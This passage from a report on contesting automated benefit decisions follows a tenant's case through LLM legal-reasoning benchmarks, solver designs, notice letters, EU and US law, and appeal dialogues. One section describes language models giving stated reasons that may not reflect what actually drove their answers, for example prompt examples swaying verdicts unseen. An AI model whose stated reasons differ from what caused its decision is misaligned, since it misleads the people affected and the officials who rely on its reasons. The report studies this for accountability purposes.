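There is evidence that a model can change without notice. If Ms A challenges her decision after two months and an official asks the model again, a different answer could result from her argument or from a change in the model, and the official cannot tell which. The office should therefore keep the original prompt and response. It should also run the old file and the new one through the same model on the same day, which at least separates the effect of her evidence from the effect of an update.

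### Attaching an exception to the right rule

Quoting an exception is easier than applying it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, use the term "silent scope omission" for an answer that applies a general rule and drops a nested exception while appearing to comply. They built a benchmark, NormBench, from 2,290 items of Chinese law, US tax law, European privacy law and company policies. For each item, annotators wrote a span-grounded deontic tree. "Deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions, and "span-grounded" means that every part of the tree points to the exact words it comes from. A simplified tree for the absence rule has two branches:

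- absent for more than 90 days, and not "for medical treatment": the benefit ends
- absent for more than 90 days, and "for medical treatment": the rule does not end the benefit

The exception appears in both branches, once as a condition and once as an exclusion, so a program can detect a tree that omits it. If the text doesn't determine which of two exceptions prevails, the annotators mark the item as ambiguous instead of picking one. The tree also doesn't specify what counts as medical treatment.

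The models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their performance dropped sharply as exceptions nested more deeply, even after the researchers controlled for text length. The models were good at finding the relevant words but often attached them to the wrong part of the rule. Asking a model to write the tree first helped mainly when an exception decided the outcome, and the results were mixed in other cases.

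Therefore, quoting the words "unless the absence was for medical treatment" in a letter does not prove that the model applied them properly. Ms A needs to see how the exception affected her count, for example "Days deducted for medical treatment: 0."

Real cases often involve several rules. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 96 scenarios, each of which required five rules. Some rules had exceptions, some conflicted, and some could not be overridden. The best score was 53.83 out of 100 when the rules came from the same kind of document and 50.27 when they came from different kinds. Models missed relevant rules, misapplied others and lost track of which conclusion depended on which. The researchers made the rules by adding complications to simple ones in five rounds, and a language model wrote the scenarios, so the tasks may be more complicated than applying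 most regulations.

A model that receives Ms A's reply must also work out what her argument changes. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) included this among twelve tasks in the ASPIC+ framework in *ArgGYM*. They gave 1,440 generated problems to 18 model variants from the Gemma, GPT-OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. GPT-OSS 120B completely solved 29.0% of the problems, Qwen3.5 27B solved 39.3%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0%. DeepSeek's score fell from 57.5% on the first five levels to 35.0% on the last five, where more arguments interact. A small Qwen model improved from 20.4% to 53.3% on new problems after training on the benchmark's tasks.

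An office has little reason to use a language model to work out which arguments stand, because a conventional program can compute this. Deveci and colleagues checked their program's results against those of a separately written program, and the two agreed throughout. A language model is more useful for turning Ms A's letter into arguments, which the conventional program cannot do.

NormBench's results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 don't show how well the models that replaced them perform, and the newer models may do much better. A buyer should ask the supplier to run such tests on the version it is selling and to repeat them after every update.

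### Why the written reasons may not be the real ones

Even a letter with complete grounds may not reveal what led the model to its answer. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. In their main tests, Simpson and colleagues asked for the verdict first and the reasoning second. Reasoning in that position can't have produced the verdict, because the model had already written it. (Some models also work through a problem in a separate text before answering, and that text can influence the verdict.)

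Asking for the reasoning first solves only part of the problem, because anything else in the prompt can also steer the answer without appearing in the reasons. The same researchers asked GPT-5.4 whether each of 308 contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. When the prompt began with a few worked examples, as is common, the model answered "yes" for 304 of them, although only about half contained such a promise. On the 154 clauses that the researchers had set aside for evaluation, it got 53.9% right with the examples and 92.9% right without them.

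Something about the examples had evidently influenced the answers more than the clauses had. If the model had also written reasons for each "yes", they would presumably have been about the clause, with no hint of the real influence. The test did not ask for reasons, so it cannot show how often reasons mislead. Zhao and colleagues do not measure this either. They check the grounds a model states, which they distinguish from the factors that caused its answer.

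Ms A might refute the stated reason without changing the decision. For example, the letter might cite the lack of a doctor's referral. She sends the referral, the office runs the model again, and the new letter cites the bill she paid herself. Each letter is plausible, and she can't tell whether any argument would change the result. An auditor can investigate this by changing one relevant fact at a time, but a single tenant can't.

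Like the bank, the office can commit in advance to withdraw the decision if its stated grounds fail. This would protect Ms A from having to contest one new ground after another. It wouldn't protect her if the model interprets "medical treatment" more strictly for tenants with foreign names. Each letter would still contain a plausible argument about clinics, so only a comparison across many tenants could reveal the bias.

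### What a solver settles

A solver removes this uncertainty from one step, because its result depends only on the formal statements it receives. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4M, a system of this kind for Chinese criminal law. One language model acts as prosecutor and another as defence lawyer, and each lists facts and statutes from the case. Another model turns both lists into logical formulas. The solver then checks whether the formulas are consistent and which statutes apply. If it finds a contradiction, it returns the smallest set of conflicting statements and the models revise them, up to three times, after which human lawyers can intervene. Finally, a "judge" model writes the verdict and the reasons.

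In the paper's example, a man with earlier drug convictions sold 2 grams of methamphetamine and six tablets. The solver checked the sentencing clauses from most to least severe. It rejected the clauses for large quantities, medium quantities, and small quantities with serious circumstances. It accepted the clause for a small quantity without serious circumstances, which allows up to three years in prison. The system's sentence was two years, while the real court had imposed one year and two months. Both fit the clause. The solver had established which clause followed from the recorded facts, but not which sentence was right within that clause's range.

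Anyone contesting this result has to look at what the solver received. The formal facts describe the quantity only as under 10 grams, so someone must have decided how to count the tablets. The defence model's output had included the facts that the man paid compensation and caused limited social harm, but neither is among the facts extracted for the solver. L4M discards facts that match no field in its formal version of the statutes. The man is then in the same position as Mr B, whose quarantine had no field.

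The check for contradictions can't find such gaps. A formal version of the absence rule that leaves out the exception for treatment is still consistent, so the solver will apply it to every tenant without reporting an error.

### How often the translation goes wrong

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on 6,232 tasks about US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Models either answered directly or translated the rule and the facts into Prolog for a solver to run. Eight general-purpose models were tested on the harder cases: GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. The table shows results for two of the newest. The first two rows are percentages of correct answers, and the others are macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives the "yes" and "no" groups of cases equal weight.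 The Prolog columns show the better result from two prompts, one with worked examples and one without.

| Hard cases | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, Prolog | Sonnet 4.5, direct | Sonnet 4.5, Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 20.7 | 27.6 | 41.2 | 21.9 |
| Baggage fees | 29.9 | 77.9 | 6.2 | 85.8 |
| Tax, yes or no | 25.8 | 24.3 | 70.0 | 43.9 |
| Immigration appeals | 58.3 | 51.5 | 7.2 | 63.1 |
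| Housing law | 17.4 | 41.1 | 32.1 | 45.0 |

Neither design scored higher on every task. Translation helped greatly with baggage fees, where the main difficulty is arithmetic, but only when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, Sonnet 4.5 scored 5.7. On the tax questions, Sonnet did much better by answering directly. Each row covers only 28 to 80 cases, so the scores have wide margins of error. They are also a poor guide to performance on everyday cases, because the researchers selected difficult ones. The newest models in the published scores are from late 2025.

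The researchers examined the translations in cases that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93% of the errors came from a wrong rule, such as the wrong statute or subsection. When models calculated tax without worked examples, 52% of the errors came from wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status, and 35% from a wrong rule. In all of these cases, even a perfect solver would have produced the wrong result.

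A right result doesn't prove that the translation is right either. Dou and colleagues had language models write the benchmark's reference programs and accepted a program if it ran and gave the known answer, with people checking only a sample. A program that omitted an exception could therefore pass if the exception made no difference to that case. An office that tests its formal absence rule only on tenants who were in hospital all year or not at all could approve a version that gets Ms A's case wrong.

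A system can also contain a solver but leave the decision to a language model. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a program with rules and exceptions. The system drops any part that won't run, and a language model then reads the remaining program, along with any answers from the solver, and gives the final answer. The researchers report better results than with ordinary prompting, but acknowledge that dropping parts may remove important information. If a typing error stops the exception for treatment from running, Ms A loses that exception. A buyer should ask what happens to parts that won't run, and whether the solver or a language model gives the final answer.

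### Arguing about the translation

Simpson and colleagues say their engine guarantees that the solver applies the formal rule correctly, but not that the system found all the relevant law or that the language model translated the law correctly. To catch bad translations, experts write test cases that a rule must pass before anyone uses it, but these tests can catch only mistakes the experts thought of.

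The facts need translating too. When the researchers tried their engine on nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each case and entered the facts, and the engine applied a stored rule. They compared this with the same model deciding directly:

| | Model with engine | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks whose rules combine several conditions | 96 of 99 | 75 of 99 |
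| Six tasks chosen at random, mostly classifying a single text | 804 of 850 | 796 of 850 |

The engine helped on the three tasks where the rule had several parts to combine, though the measured gain may be somewhat too large because the researchers had seen the test cases while adjusting the system. When the task was mainly to decide whether a text fell under one description, the engine made almost no difference, and the small gap could be chance. Whether a clinic stay is medical treatment is that kind of question, and a solver-based system needs a language model or an official to answer it, just as a direct system does.

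Moving the dispute to the translation still helps Ms A if she can see the translation. In a direct design, the model's reading of "the absence" may appear nowhere. In a solver-based design, that reading has to be written down, and an official can point to the line. A stored translation is better than one the model writes afresh for every case, because lawyers can review it in advance and two tenants with the same facts get the same result. But a mistake in a stored translation affects every tenant until someone corrects it.

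Ms A will not read Prolog, so the office has to turn the formal rule back into a sentence. If a language model writes that sentence, as L4M's judge model writes its verdicts, it may hide the mistake she needs to see. Fixed sentence patterns, like those in s(LAW), are clumsier but safer. With them, a rule that excuses only absences spent entirely in treatment would appear in her letter as "unless every day of the absence was for medical treatment". She could compare this with the regulation and object that the word "every" isn't in it.

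## Telling the person which rule was applied and why

Ms A can object to the word "every" only if the office sends her the sentence that contains it. Most people never see a system's rules or the record of their own case, so they depend on the notice, the letter that informs them of the decision. For them to contest whether a rule applies, the notice needs to include the rule and its version, the facts the office used, how it classified them, and the exceptions it considered and rejected. They also need to know what the office assumed and how to object.

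### Two letters to Ms A

The office's original letter gave one sentence of reasons. A longer letter can be worse:

> After an automated review of your account, we found that you no longer meet the residence conditions for housing benefit. We considered all relevant circumstances and exceptions. Your benefit ends on 1 March. If you disagree, you can contact us.

Under Brandes's rules for grading the platforms' statements of reasons, text was generic if it would be equally true of any decision of the same type on the same ground. By that test, everything in this letter except the date is generic. The office doesn't name any exception in its sentence about exceptions, so Ms A can't dispute a finding about a particular one or tell whether anyone thought about the clinic.

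A better letter might read:

> Your housing benefit ends on 1 March. (1) Under Section 12 of the Housing Benefit Regulation, in the version in force since January 2024, the benefit ends if a tenant is absent for more than 90 days in a year, "unless the absence was for medical treatment". (2) You were away for 97 days last year, according to the dates you gave us. You spent 12 of them, from 28 April to 9 May, in a rehabilitation clinic. (3) We did not accept the clinic stay as medical treatment because we have no doctor's referral on file. (4) We read "the absence" as all 97 days together because the rule does not mention single days. If we counted each day separately and accepted your stay as treatment, your total would be 85 and your benefit would continue. (5) We assumed your home was fit to live in, but did not check. If it was not, the absence rule does not apply to you. We know of no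 other reason for an exception, but the head of benefits can recognise one. (6) Our software added up the days, and J. Marsh, a benefits officer, decided points 3 and 4. We have no other ground for ending your benefit. (7) You can object by writing to the review team within 30 days and telling us which points are wrong. An official who did not take this decision will reply.

Ms A now knows that she has to win on both point 3 and point 4. She can send the referral for one and argue from the purpose of the exception for the other. The version in point 1 matters if the council has changed the limit. If the council had raised it to 100 days before her absence began, her 97 days away would not end her benefit, and she could find this out by comparing the letter with the current regulation. Point 5 states what nobody checked, and Mr B could also use it to see where to send his argument about the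 quarantine.

Points 6 and 7 commit the office to following a procedure as well as giving reasons. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) cites a list by Lyons and colleagues, who say an organisation should decide in advance what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable, and what type of review applies. Point 7 will be hard to write if the office has not made these decisions.

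### The record behind the letter

The office can write such a letter only if it recorded each of these points when it decided. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes sets two requirements for a sufficient decision record. What it states must be true, and someone with nothing else to go on except the sources it refers to must be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses, and they are a good test of the better letter:

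| Question | Answer in the better letter |
|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | The office asserts that the absence rule ends her benefit |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Points 3 and 4 needed a judgement |
| On what material was it decided? | The dates she gave, and a file without a referral |
| Who or what decided? | Software for the sum, a named officer for the rest |
| Under which rule, applied how? | Section 12, as read in points 3 and 4 |
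| What is the result, and how long does it hold? | The benefit ends on 1 March, but the letter has no end date |
| What does the decision not establish? | No answer |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The home was habitable, and no other exception exists |
| Can someone work it out again? | The sum, yes; the judgements only by deciding afresh |
| On what grounds, and where, can she challenge it? | Any numbered point, to the review team |

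Ms A still doesn't know whether she can claim again next year, and her landlord might take a benefit stopped for absence as proof that she had moved out. The office can address both problems by adding "You can claim again from 1 January" and "This decision does not mean that you gave up your home."

The record should contain more than the letter does, including the versions of the software and the formal rule. It should also be made at the time of the decision, because a reader cannot tell a later account from a rationalisation. One of Brandes's automatic checks flags any record made more than 24 hours after the decision.

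Such checks are useful but limited. Brandes made 164 damaged versions of three invented records. A standard format check rejected the 51 that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, including versions with a blank in place of an answer. Brandes designed both the records and the damage, so these figures don't estimate how many faults a format check would miss in practice. In a separate test, Brandes emptied each record as far as the format allowed, and the records still passed the standard check even though all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were blank. Further checks for blanks and contradictions caught these emptied records and the 113 damaged versions. However, one real platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts, and software that looks for blanks would accept that entry.

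Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the records to check whether the answers are specific enough to use. Even a careful reader can't detect a well-written false record. If an officer writes that she considered a referral she never opened, only something outside her control, such as the system's log of opened files, can reveal that the record is false. A true record of a wrong decision is still valuable because it gives a reviewer the rule and the facts needed to find the mistake.

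### How much to show

An office could try to satisfy everyone by sending the whole argument graph. With Gordon's rule for counting days, each day of absence has four premises: she was away, the rule is valid, no other rule excludes it, and she had no treatment. For 97 days that makes 388 premises, not counting those for the 90-day limit. Only 12 of them concern treatment in the clinic, and all 12 depend on the same classification. The graph might not show how "the absence" was interpreted, since the programmer settled that in writing the rule.

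If the software shortens the graph by printing only the steps that would change the result if they were wrong, it has to test combinations of steps as well as single steps. Ms A wins only if both the classification and the count change, so software that tested one step at a time would print neither. With ten steps that required a judgement, there are 45 pairs to test.

Even a thorough test covers only the facts on file, so the letter should list the rule's written exceptions whether or not they seem relevant. The absence rule has one exception and one exclusion, which fit in two sentences. If a regulation has forty exceptions, the office could print those that might apply given the file, state that it did not check the others, and enclose the full list.

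The shorter letter lets the office choose what Ms A sees first, and an office could use this to hide a weak step. The office can reduce this risk by following a written selection procedure that applies to every tenant and by giving her the full record on request. Whether people find the contested step in a letter like this needs to be tested.

### The norms behind a decision

Bayamlıoğlu (2018), in *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions*, argues that people need to know the norms behind a decision even when it comes from a trained model rather than a written regulation. Facts alone give nobody a reason to act, so any decision based on a person's data must also rely on a norm that connects the data to the result. Someone who sees only the data can correct a wrong entry but can't argue that the result should not follow from the data. Bayamlıoğlu therefore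 wants organisations to disclose the data, the norms, the context in which they and others will use the decision, and the parties responsible for it.

One of the essay's examples involves two kinds of norm. A health insurer infers from a customer's search for deep fryers that he eats deep-fried food and is therefore a health risk. It charges people with that risk a higher premium. The customer can argue that a search is poor evidence of diet, or he can accept the inference and argue that the risk does not justify the higher premium. To make the second argument, he needs the insurer's rule for setting premiums according to risk, which a description of the model would not include.

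Bayamlıoğlu concedes that a model's norms may be hard to reconstruct because the model may combine data in ways that have no ordinary meaning. A reconstruction would also share the weakness of an Anchor, since nobody adopted the rule it describes. But somebody at the insurer chose how to use the model's output and can state that choice. The essay suggests that decisions may be unlawful in themselves if those responsible can't meet its requirements. This is a proposal about what the law should be, and existing duties require less.

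### What the law required in December 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects. It does not cover decisions that an official genuinely takes, as in the better letter. An organisation may use automated decisions of this kind if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions, as one might for a housing office, must provide suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

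The EU's Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" means on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good. According to the Court's press release, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

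The words "actually applied" rule out an invented rationale, and an account of Ms A's case that left out the absence rule would hardly describe the principles applied. But the Court did not require anyone to argue that a rule applies. "Seven fewer days away and you would have kept the benefit" might largely satisfy the judgment without mentioning the clinic. The ruling also concerned Dun & Bradstreet's use of CK's data. To contest the phone operator's refusal itself, CK would need the operator's rule on which customers to refuse. The insurer's customer lacked the same kind of rule.

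Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even when a person makes the final decision. It entitles a person significantly affected by such a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The rule applied is surely a main element of the decision in Ms A's case, but the article doesn't mention rules or exceptions. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that the article will have limited practical effect, partly because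 the GDPR already contains a similar right.

The starting date for Article 86 is complicated. On 24 July 2026 the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and essential services from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The text on the EU AI Act website postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. The wording therefore allows a person to argue that a system's place on the Act's list is enough for Article 86 to apply, and an office to answer that no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027.

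Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A program that only adds up days and compares the total with 90 probably isn't an "AI system" under the Act, because the definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output. Article 86 may therefore not help Ms A, even if the office explains its decision badly.

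Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which already applies, is much more specific. When a hosting provider restricts a user's content or account, it must give the facts it relied on, disclose any use of automation, identify the legal or contractual ground, explain why the content falls under that ground, and tell the user what redress is available. In one of the 25 statements that Brandes examined, a platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension did not use. The developer can contest this by pointing to the code that uses them. This was the only statement that met the strictest standard for explaining how the rule applied, so a specific legal duty does not guarantee that platforms will give specific reasons. None of the 25 included a route for challenging the decision, but they came from a public database that has no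 field for one, and the statements sent to users may have included it.

**United States.** The duty to give notice of government decisions comes from the Constitution and doesn't depend on the technology used. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that before benefits end, a welfare recipient must get notice of the reasons and a hearing, and that the decision-maker must state the reasons for the decision and the evidence relied on. Federal rules for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, require a notice to cite the specific regulations behind the action. A court reviewing a federal agency's action considers only the grounds that the agency gave when it acted. Brandes recounts that the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones, which is close to the commitment in point 6 of the better letter.

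*Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, derives a right to contest government AI decisions from the same constitutional clause. It warns that if the legal standard is "medical necessity", the factors that the software considers must not become the only way to prove it. By the same reasoning, Ms A could use a nurse's statement to prove treatment to the housing office, even if the software recognises only referrals.

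| Duty | Name the rule? | Argue that it applies? | Have the outcome reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Only as part of the "principles actually applied" | No | Yes, under a contract or consent; otherwise it depends on the authorising law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not under this article |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the redress that the statement must describe |
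| US due process for welfare benefits | Reasons in general; Medicaid notices must cite regulations | The decision-maker must give reasons and evidence | Yes, at a hearing |

None of these texts expressly requires a decision-maker to list the exceptions it rejected or the facts it assumed. An office that wants tenants to be able to contest whether a rule applies has to do more than they require.

### Four forms of a right to contest

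Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, explain why a right to contest can still leave a person with little. They classify such rights along two axes. One is how much the lawmaker fixes in advance: a contestation rule sets details such as deadlines, while a contestation standard declares the right and leaves the details to others. The other axis separates a right to a process from one that also includes the grounds on which a challenge can succeed. For the housing office, the four combinations might look like this:

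| | Details left open | Details fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | "You may contest this decision." | "You may contest this decision within 30 days, and we will answer within 20." |
| Process and grounds | "You may contest this decision, and we must withdraw it if the absence rule does not apply to you." | The same ground, with both deadlines |

The right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR mostly belongs in the top left cell. An organisation could listen to Ms A, repeat its decision and claim to have complied. A deadline would get her an answer sooner, but a stated ground would give the official something to decide. The bottom right cell protects her best, but its thirty-day limit may be too short for a tenant who is still in the clinic, and an office that follows a fixed rule may have no power to extend it.

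Kaminski and Urban want this individual right in addition to system-wide regulation, such as audits. Ms A's case supports having both, since an audit might find the error in the formal rule without restoring her benefit.

### Cost, trade secrets and gaming

Lenders have objected to the cost of Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions, which will let consumers request human review of certain decisions. LexBlog's *Colorado's New ADMT Act* describes the act as a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law. In July, the American Financial Services Association, a trade association for consumer lenders that would bear the cost, warned that complying would require difficult operational decisions and could make credit less available and less affordable (AFSA, 2026).

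The association's own description of lending weakens the objection as it applies to notices. In a September letter on the draft rules, AFSA (2026) pointed out that a documented, consistently applied policy rule, such as a bankruptcy trigger or a minimum credit score, often determines the outcome. A lender that already has such a rule in writing can print it in every refusal at almost no cost. Explaining individual judgements and answering the people who object are expensive. The housing office can limit the cost of explanations by writing special ones only where a judgement or a choice between readings matters. It can't avoid the cost of answering objections without discouraging correct ones along with mistaken ones.

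Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding a model's details than for withholding a rule. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that, under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court did not let the company alone decide what to keep from CK. The housing regulation is public, so nobody can claim it as a secret. A supplier may have a legitimate interest in protecting its code, but the office can tell Ms A how it read "the absence" without showing her the code.

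The remaining fear is that people who know the rule will game it. A tenant who learns about the 90-day limit and comes home on day 89 is complying with it. If a tenant learns that referrals count and persuades a doctor to backdate one, that is cheating, and the office should check the date with the doctor's practice. Keeping the rule secret would also hurt honest tenants, who wouldn't know which document to send.

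The fear is more reasonable when an organisation relies on indirect signs, because people can change a sign without changing what it is supposed to indicate. If the office picks files to inspect by looking for low electricity use, a tenant who knows this can leave the lights on, so the office may have good reason not to publish that method. But once it uses a meter reading as evidence that Ms A was away on a particular day, it has to show her the reading, because she may be able to prove that she was at home during a power cut.

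## Receiving a challenge and correcting the decision or the rule

Suppose Ms A received the better letter, with its numbered points, and sends the review team this reply:

> I was ill, not on holiday. My doctor sent me to the clinic and I enclose his letter of 20 April. Nobody could have come home from there, so those 12 days should not count. I would also lose my flat, which cannot be right.

Somebody has to work out which steps of the justification she disputes, answer her on each, recalculate the result and tell her what changed. If her objection also reveals a mistake in how the office wrote the rule, somebody has to decide whether to correct it for everyone.

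### From a letter to arguments

| In her letter | Step it attacks | As an argument |
|---|---|---|
| "My doctor sent me to the clinic" | Point 3, the classification of the stay | A doctor referred her, so the stay was medical treatment |
| "Nobody could have come home from there" | Point 4, the reading of "the absence" | The exception protects people who cannot come home, which was true on each of the 12 days, so each drops out |
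| "I would also lose my flat" | None | A plea to depart from the rule, for an official who has that power |

Before it decides, the team should send Ms A this table and ask whether it has understood her. She can lose the case because of a wrong entry, for example if an official records a challenge to the counting rule only as a claim that the benefit should continue. If her letter said only "This is wrong, I was ill", the team should ask her about the clinic instead of rejecting the letter for not saying which point she disputes.

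A language model can draft the table. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, propose that the model only suggest arguments, while a conventional solver works out which ones to accept. Each argument comes with a pointer to the words it came from, so an official can spot one that the model invented. When someone adds or removes an argument, the solver recalculates the whole graph of arguments, so a doctor who enters a contraindication may see the recommended drug change.

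*Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes a simulated court in which a defendant's objection is valid only if the original case text supports it and it differs from the judgment. This test keeps out invented facts, but it would also exclude Ms A's referral, which was not in the original file.

### Grounds for a challenge

Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, list kinds of argument that a person might bring against an automated decision. The tenants' versions here are invented:

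| Ground | A tenant's version |
|---|---|
| Values | "It is unfair to take a home from someone for being ill." |
| Norms | "Your own policy is to hear tenants before you stop a benefit." |
| Factual error | "I was away for 79 days, not 97." |
| Wrongly selected norm | "You used the rule for council flats, and I rent privately." |
| Norm put into operation incorrectly | "You treat the exception as all or nothing, but it works day by day." |
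| Misplaced "counts as" | "You counted my clinic stay as ordinary absence, but it was medical treatment." |
| Similarity | "Mr C had the same kind of stay and kept his benefit." |
| Counterexample | "You said only a referral can prove treatment, but a discharge report proves it too." |

A misplaced "counts as" is a wrong classification, and Ms A contests point 3 on that ground. For point 4, she argues that the office put the exception into operation incorrectly. Dignum and colleagues call their list of grounds illustrative. They think an institution that wants software to arbitrate would need a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence, and that people should be able to contest that list too. Otherwise, an office could protect its reading of "the absence" by leaving incorrect operation off the form.

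### Ms A's objection as a dialogue

In the dialogue that Dignum and colleagues propose, the person affected and a representative of the system take turns adding arguments. A supposition, the weakest type of argument, asserts its conclusion without support. The other side can dispute it by asserting the opposite, which amounts to asking "why?" An association argument derives its conclusion from premises, each of which is a supposition that the other side can also dispute. A perception argument, the strongest type, rests on an observed fact, such as the date on an identity card.

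| Turn | Argument | Type | Does the decision stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Office | Your benefit ends. | Supposition | Yes |
| 2. Ms A | It should not end. | Supposition | No |
| 3. Office | You were away for 97 days, and more than 90 ends the benefit. | Association | Yes |
| 4. Ms A | Twelve of those days were treatment and drop out, which leaves 85. | Association | No |
| 5. Office | We have no referral on file, so the stay was not treatment. | Association | Yes |
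| 6. Ms A | Here is my doctor's letter. | Perception | No |
| 7. Office | "The absence" means all 97 days together, because the rule does not mention single days. | Association | Yes |
| 8. Ms A | The exception exists because patients cannot come home, which was true on each day. | Association | No |
| 9. Office | (No stronger argument) | – | Appeal upheld |

Each argument has to reverse the current result, so the last column alternates. The dialogue ends when one side cannot do this. Ms A wins her appeal if the office runs out of arguments first, and otherwise loses it.

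Her argument in turn 4 defeats the office's because the regulation contains an explicit exception. Her argument depends on two assumptions, that the stay was treatment and that days drop out one by one, which the office disputes in turns 5 and 7. In turn 6 the office might answer that its empty referral field is also an observed fact. But the office observed only that nobody had entered a referral, which is compatible with the letter she now produces.

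Turn 8 is harder because it sets an argument from purpose against an argument from wording, and neither is obviously stronger. Dignum and colleagues leave the ranking of such arguments to the context or to further argument. If the office's representative ranks them, the office can win whenever it likes. But Dignum and colleagues also describe accountability as answering to a forum with authority to question and pass judgment, so that forum should rank the arguments. Here the forum is the review official, who took no part in the original decision. If she ranks the wording higher and Ms A has nothing to add, the appeal fails.

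The paper is a proposal and contains no trial with real appeals. A tenant could lose because she is tired, ill or unaware of the next argument. The review official can reduce this risk by raising arguments that the file supports, whichever side they help.

In this example the official accepts the argument from purpose. The software counts 85 days, so the absence rule and any demand for repayment based on it fall away. Dignum and colleagues suggest attaching obligations to each possible ending of a dialogue, so that an upheld appeal creates a duty to act. The office might write:

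> We have changed our decision. On point 3, we accept your clinic stay as medical treatment because of your doctor's letter of 20 April. On point 4, we now count each day separately because the exception protects tenants who cannot come home. Your total is 85 days, so the absence rule does not apply to you. We will pay everything due since 1 March by Friday. We did not decide your point about losing the flat because we no longer needed to.

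If Ms A had won on point 3 and lost on point 4, her benefit would still end, but the letter should report the change to point 3. She could then take the remaining question to a court without proving her treatment again.

### Finding the issues and leaving them to a court

Gordon's Pleadings Game only identifies the issues and leaves them for a trial to decide. A party can concede a statement, deny it, defend a claim with an argument, or declare a new rule. Denying a claim only demands proof of it and does not commit the party to its opposite. On each turn a party must answer every relevant open statement, and a statement is relevant only while the claim it concerns is still at issue.

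Each statement gets at most one answer, so the game must end. If no issues remain, the program can determine a winner, who is entitled to judgment without a trial. Otherwise the game is a draw. The dispute over the oil tanker ended in a draw, but by then the lenders had agreed that the ship was movable, and had also agreed on which of the two laws was newer and which came from the higher authority, so the court did not need to spend time on those points.

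Ms A would concede the 97 days and the validity of the absence rule. If the office had doubts about her referral, it would deny both that the stay was treatment and that days drop out of the count one by one. The review official would then receive a page with the two open questions and the arguments on each. Running out of arguments harms a party less here than in the dialogue of Dignum and colleagues, because denying a claim is enough to keep it open for the court.

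Gordon's rules suit lawyers better than tenants. Each statement gets only one answer, so a party has to make her best argument the first time, and she may not retract a claim. If Ms A conceded the 97 days and then found a train ticket showing that she came home on 2 June, she could not withdraw the concession under a strict version of the rules. An office could keep the list of issues but let tenants amend their answers until it decides.

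Under another of Gordon's norms, a party who concedes that a rule is valid must accept it for everything that meets its conditions. If the office accepts as a rule that days of treatment do not count, it can't refuse to apply that rule to the next tenant with a referral. Within the game, the norm binds only the parties in a single lawsuit, so to treat tenants alike, an office needs some way to carry the concession from one file to the next.

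### Correcting one case

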